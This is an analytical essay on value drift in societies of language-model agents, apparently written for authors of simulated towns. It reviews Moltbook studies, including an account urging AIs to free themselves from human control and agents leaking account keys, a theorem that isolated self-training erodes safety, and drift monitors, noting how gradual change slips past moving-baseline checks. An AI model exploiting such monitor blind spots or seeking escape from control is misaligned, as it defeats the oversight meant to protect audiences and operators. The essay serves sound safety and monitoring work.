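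Li relies on the same outage to validate the test. The outage reset every agent's login, so agents with attentive owners should have come back first. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. But Li also explains a later rise in the autonomous share by saying that scheduled agents resumed before people did, which conflicts with the claim that agents with attentive owners came back first.

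Human influence also ranges from writing a post to suggesting its topic. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* argues that much of the site is machine-written, and mentions that when the writer Scott Alexander connected an agent, its posts read much like the others. A person could still have chosen the subject of a machine-written post. As *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) concludes, public records alone can't show how far the agents' own decisions drove what they did.

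### Crustafarianism

The site's most famous invention was Crustafarianism, a religion about crustaceans and moulting. Its founding post, on 29 January, announced that the Church of Molt was open and had 63 seats left for prophets. The religion gained five tenets and a scripture called the Book of Molt, and other agents said they had joined.

Li found that the account that founded the religion posted at irregular intervals, and that the religion's share of the site's content fell from 0.51% before the outage to 0.18% afterwards. Li concludes that people started the religion and kept it going. That is plausible, but fads also fade by themselves, and the outage changed who was posting. For example, promotional posts rose from 20% to 28%.

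Wang and colleagues treat Crustafarianism as a hallucination that became an identity for the entire community, but even before the outage, only about one post or comment in 200 concerned it. Joining an obvious joke also doesn't show that an agent has lost track of the facts. Nobody can be sure which of the later converts on Moltbook had a person behind them, whereas in Project Sid, Altera at least knew who had planted Pastafarianism.

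### What the datasets show

*The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) covers 232,000 posts and 2.2 million comments from Moltbook's first 12 days. Most of the posts were mild. One classifier rated 66.6% as neutral, 19.5% as positive and 13.9% as negative, and another found that anger was the main emotion in only 63. But some agents published passwords and the keys to paid accounts, a serious breach that a search for hostile language would miss.

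Researchers disagree about whether the agents influenced one another. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents during the site's first month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards, and converged on and enforced the norms of particular communities. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that agents barely adapted to feedback or to the agents they interacted with, and no lasting leaders emerged. Both could be right if agents picked up a community's usual format without changing what they wrote about. The naming game is better evidence that agents can form conventions, because its researchers controlled every prompt.

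A slower change was that many agents' writing became less varied. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, analysed 13.5 million posts and comments from January to June. They measured how much an agent's writing varied within a week, on a scale where identical texts score 0 and two unrelated Reddit posts score about 0.89. Agents they could follow for eight weeks averaged 0.49, while comparable Reddit users averaged 0.79. During an agent's first four weeks, its score fell by about 0.013 a week. The decline was small, and only 65% of agents had a downward trend, but it happened even though owners could steer their agents throughout.

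Interviews with 11 owners and a survey of 53 suggest why some agents' output stayed varied. Their owners tended to value originality, supply a wide range of material and change it when the output became repetitive. One owner, who had built an agent to discuss food affordability, noticed that it always responded to the same things and widened its scope to finance. Owners of less varied agents also noticed repetition but minded it less. Lai and colleagues chose the agents by how varied their output was, so the study can't establish that the material caused the variety. Still, an occasional human presence was evidently not enough to prevent narrowing.

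### Three properties that supposedly cannot coexist

According to Wang and colleagues, a society of agents can't combine continuous self-evolution, complete isolation and unchanging safety. Self-evolution means that the agents keep learning from their own interactions, and isolation means that no human corrects them after the start.

To measure safety, Wang and colleagues compare two probability distributions. *P*ₜ(*z*) is the probability that the society produces the output *z* in round *t*. The reference distribution, π\*(*z*), is the probability that *z* would have under ideal human standards. Nobody could write π\* out in full, and the proof doesn't require it. It assumes only that π\* puts nearly all its probability on a set of safe outputs. The gap between the two is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

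*D*(π\* ‖ *P*ₜ) = Σ π\*(*z*) log [π\*(*z*) / *P*ₜ(*z*)]

The sum runs over all possible outputs. It is zero when the distributions match, and it grows fastest when the society almost never does something that is common in the reference. In the invented town, the reference could be how the author wants the guard to respond to thefts. The table uses natural logarithms to compare this reference with two guards who have drifted.

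| Response to a theft | Author's reference | Guard who rarely gives warnings | Guard who has turned violent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest | 80% | 98% | 65% |
| Warning | 19% | 1% | 15% |
| Beating | 1% | 1% | 20% |
| KL divergence | 0 | 0.40 | 0.18 |

By this measure, a guard who beats one thief in five is closer to the reference than a guard who has almost stopped giving warnings but is no more violent than before. Proving that the divergence grows therefore does not prove that a society becomes dangerous, since it may only have become monotonous.

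The isolation condition concerns the agents' weights, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. If Θₜ stands for the weights of all the agents in round *t*, the condition is

P(Θₜ₊₁ | Θₜ, π\*) = P(Θₜ₊₁ | Θₜ)

In each round, the agents generate *N* outputs, may filter them by their own criteria, and then train on the result. Knowing the reference would not help someone who already knew the current weights to predict the next ones.

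### How rare behaviour disappears

If a behaviour makes up a share *p* of the outputs, the chance that none of the *N* training examples contains it is

(1 − *p*)ᴺ

Suppose the town's agents retrain every night on a sample of 1,000 examples of what they did, and 0.1% of their output is the guard refusing a bribe from the mayor. The chance that a night's sample contains no refusals is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 36.8%.

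| Share of outputs | Chance of no example in 1,000 | Chance of no example in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Less than 0.01% | Practically zero |
| 0.1% | 36.8% | Less than 0.01% |
| 0.01% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

When the sample contains no refusals, training gives the model no direct reason to keep refusing. Wang and colleagues also make a locality assumption that if the sample contains nothing similar to the missing behaviour either, the behaviour's expected probability shrinks by at least a fixed fraction, apart from a small remainder.

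If the fraction is 20% and the remainder is zero, missing refusals for one night reduces them from 0.1% to 0.08% of output. The chance of missing them the next night rises from 36.8% to 44.9%, and to 52.7% after a second miss. The lost probability may shift to accepting bribes or to other safe behaviour, such as arresting thieves, but the divergence grows in both cases.

### Where the proof falls short

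The theorem is weaker than the claim that the three properties can't coexist. It assumes that some valued behaviour has already become so rare that samples often miss it, and the corollary is only that isolated societies "typically" degrade. The proof doesn't show that every society reaches that stage. A nightly sample of 10,000 examples would hardly ever miss a behaviour that makes up 0.1% of the town's output.

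The locality assumption also covers only the nights when the behaviour is missing. If a model starts with a refusal rate of 0.1% and exactly reproduces the frequencies in a training sample of 1,000 examples, its refusal rate drops to zero 36.8% of the time. The rest of the time it averages 0.158%, so the average over all possible nights is still 0.1%. Refusals can die out, because a behaviour with zero probability never comes back, but so can any other rare behaviour. In a mostly honest town, accepting bribes may be rarer than refusing them, so chance could well eliminate bribe-taking first.

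Real models don't copy frequencies so neatly, since training on one task can change how they handle another. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports that agents became less safe even when they learned only from harmless experience, and identifies experience of carrying out tasks as a main cause. This finding makes the worry about isolated societies more credible, but it came from testing agents and doesn't follow from the arithmetic of sampling.

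Wang and colleagues also use the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory according to which processing a signal can't add information about its source. Here it gives

*I*(π\*; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ *I*(π\*; Θₜ)

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that knowing one uncertain quantity reveals about another. They conclude that information about safety inevitably decays. But the sign is "less than or equal to", so the information may stay the same for ever. A program that copies the guard's persona unchanged every night loses nothing.

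Applying mutual information to π\* is also a problem, because Wang and colleagues define π\* as one fixed distribution. A fixed quantity has no uncertainty for the weights to reduce, so the mutual information is zero from the start and the inequality reduces to 0 ≤ 0.

The inequality becomes meaningful if the reference is random. For example, an author might toss a coin to decide whether a guard should be strict or lenient, then train the guard accordingly. The guard's weights now carry information about the toss, and isolated training can't increase it. Even then, this information doesn't measure good conduct, because a guard that reliably did the opposite of what the author chose would reveal the result of the toss just as well as an obedient one.

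Isolation removes a safeguard, which is a good reason for concern. But *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) points out, about agents that train on their own output, that when a theorem's conditions are broken, its guarantee no longer applies, but this doesn't prove that the opposite happens. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (November 2026) still treats it as an open question whether a loop without human input can stay safe, though it reports declines in safety along every route of self-modification it examines. In one case, the share of unsafe tasks completed by an agent that operates a computer through its screen rose from 39.5% to 55.3%.

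### Why Moltbook is a poor test

Moltbook did not meet the isolation condition, although Wang and colleagues describe it as a closed system without human intervention. Its agents had owners who could prompt them at any time. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reports that the agents also worked outside the site as personal assistants and programmers, so they kept receiving requests and corrections from people.

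The agents also changed mostly by gathering new context, such as posts and memories, while the companies that made their models controlled the weights. But the proof is about retraining. If the town's guard runs on a model with fixed weights, ten days without being offered a bribe won't make the model less able to refuse one on the eleventh. The guard may still accept it because of what is now in its memory, but the sampling argument doesn't describe that process.

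The examples are open to other explanations. In one, an account called WinWard urged AI systems to free themselves from human control, and other agents agreed enthusiastically. Wang and colleagues say the agents were flattering one another because they lacked human feedback. Li identifies WinWard as one of four accounts that together posted 32% of the comments in the early data, nearly all on a single day. When two or more of the four commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, which suggests one person was running them with a script.

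In another example, which Wang and colleagues call a collusion attack, an agent published a secret key to its owner's account. The agents that replied joked about it, but they also warned others not to use the key and recommended replacing it, which is roughly what a sensible person would advise.

Wang and colleagues also compare the loss of safety to the growth of disorder in a closed system, but this analogy doesn't settle the matter either. One of their examples of decay is an agent that repeatedly answers a call for rebellion with the same bland compliment, yet that behavior is more orderly. Since the analogy is compatible with both more and less disorder, an author can't use it to predict which to expect.

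### Twenty rounds of self-training

The experiment is closer to what the theorem describes. Wang and colleagues built two closed systems of agents running on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In the first, one agent wrote questions, another learned by answering them, and the results helped train both. In the second, agents discussed topics, summarized what they had learned, and stored the summaries in memory.

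Each system ran for 20 rounds. After every round, the researchers tested how well the agents resisted attempts to make them answer 50 harmful requests and how truthfully they answered 817 factual questions. In the system that retrained its agents, the harmfulness of the answers rose from 3.6 to 4.1, on a scale from 1 (no harm) to 5 (extreme harm), and truthfulness fell. In the memory system, resistance to harmful requests fell more slowly but truthfulness fell faster. Wang and colleagues suggest that the summaries passed on errors and reinforced them.

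A score of 3.6 is already high, so the agents had little protection against these attacks to begin with. The experiment shows weak safeguards getting weaker, and it is less informative about what would happen to a model with strong ones.

It also can't show that isolation caused the decline, because Wang and colleagues report no comparison group that received outside feedback. Any kind of training might have had a similar effect. For example, Brach and colleagues trained a somewhat larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, on Moltbook posts. In the version with the most training, its score on one measure from the same truthfulness test fell from 36.6% to 18.7%. Training on the same quantity of Reddit posts lowered it to 21.4%, which suggests that agents' writing is not especially harmful to train on.

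### What has to come from outside

These objections still allow a weaker conclusion, that an isolated society can't systematically learn more about its author's wishes than it knew at the start and may lose some of what it knew. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) describes a model that judged whether answers followed the rules implied by a conversation. The model had no fixed list of rules and was trained using its own earlier verdicts. It accepted fewer answers each round until it rejected nearly all of them, although the answers had not changed. Drift in an isolated system can therefore make a character too strict as easily as too lenient. An author should be especially careful with a director or monitor that learns from its own past decisions.

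Agreement inside the society can't replace an outside check. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) reports an experiment in which closed self-training hardly improved accuracy, while versions with independent verification did about 45 percentage points better. The closed system remained just as consistent with its own evidence, so internal agreement didn't reveal which systems were improving. The experiment concerned accuracy, not values, but the same caution applies if every resident of a town reports that the law is in good order.

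Outside input must be relevant to a bound to help keep agents within it. *Entropy-Reservoir Bregman Projection* (2025) argues that a flow of outside data is necessary, and almost sufficient, to keep models stable when they train on their own output, meaning that the output stays varied. A daily weather report might keep the town's conversations from becoming repetitive, as varied material seems to have done for some agents on Moltbook, but it would not help keep the guard honest.

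The reference can be a copy of the law and the personas that the agents can't edit, so a person doesn't have to supply it every time. For this to work, the program must keep comparing the agents' conduct with the copy and act on any differences. Wang and colleagues' own proposals (outside verification, checkpoints and rollback) include comparing agents with the model they started from, which requires no new human judgement.

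A stored copy can't settle questions its author never considered. Suppose the residents begin to pay one another with written promises, and the carter forges one. The law against theft, written before the simulation began, mentions only goods. The residents can decide whether forgery counts as theft, but their decision adds no information about what the author would have wanted. An author who cares about the answer has to notice the forgery and add a line to the law.

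## Detecting drift before an audience sees it

*Nothing, Forever* was an animated parody of the sitcom *Seinfeld* that language models wrote while it streamed on Twitch day and night. In February 2023, its main character, a comedian called Larry Feinberg, told the audience he was thinking of doing a bit about how being transgender is a mental illness. Twitch suspended the channel for 14 days.

The makers, Mismatch Media, gave more than one account of what went wrong. In Vice's *AI-Generated ‘Seinfeld’ Show Banned on Twitch After Transphobic Standup Bit*, a staff member explains that OpenAI's GPT-3 Davinci, the model that wrote the dialogue, began to fail that evening and left the show cycling through empty rooms. To keep it on air, the staff switched to Curie, an older and less sophisticated model. They said OpenAI's moderation tools had worked with Davinci but not with Curie. The team later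 corrected this, saying they had "mistakenly believed" they were using OpenAI's moderation system, according to Engadget's *The AI Seinfeld show 'Nothing, Forever' is back on Twitch*. In an email quoted in The Guardian's *AI-generated Seinfeld parody banned on Twitch over transphobic standup bit* (2023), co-founder Skyler Hartle traced the missing moderation to the Davinci set-up, which suggests that moderation was already missing before the switch.

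So nothing checked Larry's lines before they aired. If moderation had been missing all along, the weeks of earlier broadcasts were clean only because Davinci seldom wrote such jokes. The staff could have found out whether the filter worked by sending it a line it should block, and repeating the test whenever they changed models. The empty rooms were also a warning, and a program that put up a holding screen when the dialogue stopped would have kept Curie off the air.

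Drift is harder to catch than a fault, such as a change of model in one evening, because each line may look acceptable when read alone.

### What a monitor needs

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes monitoring as change detection. The monitor tracks a stream of observations that may shift away from a baseline, and raises an alarm to signal a shift. A good monitor rarely raises an alarm before the shift happens, and raises one soon after it does.

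The author has to choose a baseline, a signal to compare with it, and a threshold at which a difference counts as drift. To protect an audience, the author also has to run the broadcast behind the simulation by at least as long as a check takes, which might be two seconds for a filter to read a line or two minutes for a person to decide.

Slow drift may take days to show up in any signal. If the audience only watches, the author can run the town a week ahead of the broadcast, which leaves time to act before the drift airs. That isn't possible if viewers vote on what the characters do next, because the simulation has to wait for their votes. These viewers will see the drift begin, and monitoring can only limit how much more of it they see.

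### Choosing a signal

Checks against the world state are the most reliable, as when Akkil and colleagues used the credit ledger to confirm that agents' claims of poverty were false. But many bounds, such as "the town is friendly", can't be checked this way because the world state doesn't record them.

A classifier can check the characters' speech for breaches, but many of its flags will be false. Suppose the characters speak 10,000 lines a day and ten of them break a bound. A classifier that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will produce about 109 flags, about 100 of them false. Watching the daily total doesn't help much either. If the number of breaches doubled, the expected total would rise only to 118, and the total varies by about ten from day to day by chance alone.

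One way to detect drift in personas is to ask each character the same few questions every evening and compare the answers with the written persona as well as the first day's answers.

Drift in groups needs to be measured separately from drift in single agents. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes a language model, called the AI Anthropologist, that read the logs of single agents and of communities that a program had detected. It tagged events, longer behaviours and emergent patterns, and gave each tag a reference to the log and a confidence score. An author could use such tags to find quarrels and check them for factions.

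*Agent Drift* (2026) combines many measures into one index, where 1 means perfect stability. An alarm sounds if the index stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions. Coordination between agents has a weight of 0.25, so if it fell to zero while every other measure stayed perfect, the index would be exactly 0.75 and the alarm would not sound. Agreement between agents also counts as stability, so that part of the index would improve if all ten characters came to agree that stale bread is free.

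### Searching the log for stories

Some drift is easier to recognise in a story than in a number. *Curating Simulated Storyworlds* (Ryan, 2018) introduced the term "story sifting", which means searching a simulation's records for sequences of events that make a good story. People first did this by hand. During performances of *Bad News*, an interactive theatre piece, a team member searched the records of a simulated American town for material. *Curating Simulated Storyworlds (James Ryan)* (2019), a post on Emily Short's blog, describes how Ryan then tried to automate the search and made a podcast from the results.

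Early sifters could find a story only after it had ended. Kreminski, Dickinson and Mateas (2021), in *Winnow*, presented a language for patterns that a program can follow while events are still unfolding. One of their patterns, adapted from Ryan, has three steps:

1. One character harms another.
2. The victim hatches a plan for revenge.
3. The victim sets fire to something that belongs to the first character.

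If the miller cheats the carter, the program opens a partial match with both names filled in. When the carter plans revenge, the program advances the match but keeps the earlier version in case the carter later makes a different plan. Unrelated events do not change the match. The author can write exceptions, such as a reconciliation that cancels it. At step two, the program can warn the author, who still has time to prevent the fire or film it.

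The program took an average of 0.09 seconds to compare a new event with 100 partial matches, and 0.9 seconds with 1,000. That is fast enough for a town, but every small injury starts another partial match. Kreminski and colleagues suggest deleting matches that haven't advanced in a long time. An author who deletes them too soon will miss grudges that take weeks to develop.

The method also depends on what the log contains. Ryan's simulation recorded a revenge scheme as an event, whereas a generative agent might only write in its diary that the miller will be sorry. A language model would have to turn such sentences into events, and any mistakes it made would carry over into the sifter's results. Kreminski, Wardrip-Fruin and Mateas add in *Authoring for Story Sifters* that most simulations don't record which event caused which. In a town run by language models, the program could at least save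 the list of memories in each prompt, which would narrow down the possible causes.

A sifter finds only the stories that somebody thought to describe in a pattern. No author would have written a pattern for a café owner who slowly takes up Shakespeare, for example. Four high-school interns wrote working patterns in an earlier sifting language after a day's training, so the main difficulty is anticipating what to describe, not writing the patterns.

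Patterns can still help detect drift in norms. The pattern "somebody takes a loaf without paying, the baker sees it, and nobody objects" describes an act of mercy if it occurs once. If it occurs more and more often, the townspeople may be coming to accept theft, and the author needs a way to tell a real increase from a chance fluctuation.

### Adding up small excesses

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, is a standard way to do this. Suppose the town normally has two violations a day and the author wants to know if the rate rises to four. The program keeps a running total *S*. Each day it adds that day's violations, *x*, and subtracts three, the midpoint between the two rates. The total never goes below zero:

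*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − 3)

In this example, the rate rises on the sixth day.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Running total | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 |

The busy third day has no lasting effect on the total because the quiet fourth day cancels it. The alarm sounds on day 8 if it is set to go off when the total reaches 3, and on day 10 if the threshold is 5. The next table shows how each threshold performs over the long run if violations occur independently of one another, along with a simpler rule applied to each day separately.

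| Alarm rule | Average days between false alarms | Average days to notice a rise to four |
|---|---|---|
| Running total reaches 3 | 37 | 3.3 |
| Running total reaches 5 | About 190 | 5.2 |
| Seven or more violations in one day | About 220 | 9.0 |

Raising the threshold from 3 to 5 makes false alarms about five times rarer and delays the real alarm by two days. The single-day rule gives about as few false alarms as the higher threshold but takes nearly four days longer, because it triggers only on a day with seven or more violations.

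These figures are for one chart. With a separate chart for each of ten characters, the lower threshold will produce a false alarm roughly every four days. Violations in a town also come in clusters, and a single brawl with eight punches would set off all three rules. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) also objects that the classic methods need a known or simple baseline distribution, which free text doesn't have.

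Counting violations also reveals drift only once violations have become more frequent. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026) compares such a count with a monitor that watches the whole mix of decisions, including permitted ones. Both had a false-positive rate of at most 5%, but the monitor gave a median warning of 65 steps before an observable violation, while the count gave 12. Because the researchers designed the simulated drift to change permitted behaviour first, the result shows that such a gap is possible, but not that it is typical. A guard might well drift this way, though, by replacing arrests with warnings for a week before starting to ignore thefts.

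### A baseline that moves

Healthy towns also change, so a monitor that compares everything with the first week will soon flag all of it. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, tested this with five agents that answered questions and learned from one another. The correct answers to some questions changed over time. The researchers combined all the agents' answers into a single number describing the state of the group, and raised an alarm when that number moved too far from its average.

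Ordinary learning caused repeated false alarms when the baseline was fixed, but these mostly stopped when the baseline moved with recent behaviour. The researchers then made one agent give bad answers. The moving baseline exposed an abrupt change at once, but when the agent changed gradually, the baseline moved with it and the group's measurement mostly stayed within its limits. The other agents became less accurate.

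Helm and colleagues prove that a monitor of this kind loses its power to detect a lasting shift once the whole reference period falls after the shift. CUSUM absorbs slow drift if its baseline moves, and adds up legitimate change if its baseline is fixed. They conjecture that no monitor can both tolerate learning and catch every adversary.

A fictional town's author is better placed to detect drift than someone watching an open network, because the author can say in advance which changes are welcome. Prices and friendships can be measured against a moving baseline, but the guard's honesty should be measured against the persona as originally written. If the guard becomes one percentage point more lenient each week, a comparison with the previous week will only ever show a one-point change, while a comparison with the persona will show 20 points after 20 weeks.

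### Error rates so far

No one appears to have published error rates for drift monitors in a persistent town of generative characters. The closest tests use simpler populations or single conversations, and most of their results are discouraging.

Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, studied groups of 12 agents running on Llama 3.1 8B. Pairs of agents decided whether to escalate or dismiss a security alert, and the prompt promised points for agreeing. The researchers first let honest agents play and measured how an agent's choice depended on what its last five partners had done. From this they forecast how often honest agents would dismiss the alert if two, four or five members of the group always did. They recorded the forecasts before running the tests, and all three were within one percentage point of the result. (Guessing 65% every time would also have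 met their target of five points.)

It was much harder to warn of a particular event. The early-warning signal scored 0.58 to 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With false positives limited to 10%, it gave advance warning of only one of 18 events.

In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) likewise measured how agents responded to different numbers of contacts, then predicted how far posts would spread through a network, including the tipping points. Both studies suggest that an author can learn in advance how easily a population's behavior changes. That helps the author decide how many troublemakers a town can tolerate, but not detect when its behavior has started to change.

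*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports on alarm rules for single conversations. Researchers developed the rules on one model and then applied them unchanged to two others.

| Rule and model | Drifting dialogues detected | Stable dialogues wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, Llama 3 70B | 6 of 18 | – |
| CUSUM, Gemma 3 12B | 1 of 18 | – |
| Simple threshold, Llama 3 70B | 11 of 18 | 6 of 12 |
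| Simple threshold, Gemma 3 12B | 16 of 18 | 3 of 12 |

The two rules used different measures of the dialogue, so the table doesn't show that CUSUM is the worse method. The first planned change came at turn 34, but one monitor couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40 because it needed that many turns to fill its windows.

*Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found the familiar trade-off in agents that learn by trial and error rather than through language. Settings that detected a change earlier also produced many more false alarms. In one test, the detector caught the change in only one run out of three, and long after it had happened.

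### Does the first week reveal the outcome?

Akkil and colleagues are more optimistic. They report that the crime curves of their five towns diverged within the first week, and that each town's overall outcome was essentially fixed by then. They conclude that predicting a long run from its first days looks feasible, which would save authors a lot of money and embarrassment.

The Grok and GPT-5-mini towns ended in the first week. The other towns were less settled by then than the claim suggests, since Flora's arson in the mixed town was still getting worse in the second week, and fraud in the Claude town began only that week.

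The four single-model towns also used different models, and repeated runs of each town turned out much alike, so anyone who knew which model a town used could have predicted its outcome before the simulation started. Early behaviour would improve that prediction only if towns with the same model and characters ended differently, and if differences in their first weeks predicted how each would end.

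With only five towns, a researcher can also easily find a sign that seems to predict the outcome. Three of the towns ended with fewer than half their agents alive. A measure unrelated to survival has a one in ten chance of being highest in those three towns, and the same chance of being lowest in them. If a researcher tries ten such measures, all independent of each other, the chance that at least one perfectly separates those three towns from the other two is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

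A proper test would need many runs of the same town. The researchers would define "collapse" beforehand, use some of the runs to develop a forecasting rule, and then seal the rule's predictions for the remaining runs after seven days, much as Magistrali and Shani sealed theirs. Towns that had already collapsed by the seventh day wouldn't count. The rule would also have to beat a forecaster who knows only how often such towns collapse. If eight in ten do, that forecaster can be right 80% of the time by always predicting collapse.

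A perfect score means little in a small test. A rule that is wrong a quarter of the time has a 5.6% chance of getting ten forecasts out of ten right. With 30 held-out towns, the chance of a perfect score falls to about 0.02%, but running 30 towns for 15 days each takes 450 days of simulation.

### What a repair does to the town's history

After an alarm, the author can pause the town and lose only time. If the only problem is one ugly scene, the author can also cut it from the broadcast. But the characters will still remember it, and may puzzle viewers by quarrelling next week about something they never saw on air.

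Wang and colleagues, who argued that isolated societies must lose their alignment, recommend checkpoints and rollback for larger problems. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the whole town. It must include every character's memories, plans and relationships as well as the world state. If a rollback restored only the loaves and coins, the characters would remember spending money they still had.

CUSUM gives a rough idea of how far to roll back. In the example, the running total was last at zero on day 5, so the drift probably began after that, and the author could restore that evening's checkpoint. This erases five days for everybody. If the carter and the miller made peace on day 8, that is lost and may not happen again, because a language model rarely generates the same events twice. Rollback also doesn't remove the cause of the drift. The author should restart several copies from the checkpoint,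 and if most of them drift again, the trouble lies in the set-up or began before the checkpoint.

Rolling back a simulation doesn't erase what its audience remembers. *Nothing, Forever* returned in March 2023 and soon had an all-new cast, for reasons its makers said they couldn't disclose. In 404 Media's *‘This…Is Horrible’*, co-creator Brian Habersberger recalls that fans had been writing articles about a character's former wives and jobs, then found that the show no longer acknowledged the character had ever existed. To many of them, he says, "we murdered these characters, and we didn't even give them a funeral."

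Memory pruning deletes chosen memories and leaves the rest, so it destroys less. The author might delete the guard's memory of letting the carter keep a stolen loaf, but neighbours who saw it can tell the guard about it the next day. Any conclusions the guard drew from it, such as "hungry people deserve mercy", also survive unless the program recorded where they came from. If the author finds and deletes everything, the guard may not know why the carter is grateful.

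Removing the characters who caused the trouble may not be enough. After Magistrali and Shani removed the committed agents, the others' average behaviour moved back towards its original level, but all four groups later returned temporarily to the state the attack had produced. Those agents remembered only five interactions, so the bad influence could fade quickly. It would probably last longer in a town where characters keep their memories for weeks.

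Outside verification prevents some of this damage if it comes early enough. Before the program stores a claim as a fact, it can compare the claim with the world state or ask a person to approve it. This leaves the simulation's history unchanged but prevents some later events. If the program had checked the guard's story about the mayor ordering six free loaves, the baker would never have believed it, and the scandal would not have happened. An author who wants scandals could let characters believe what they like about one another and verify only claims about the law.
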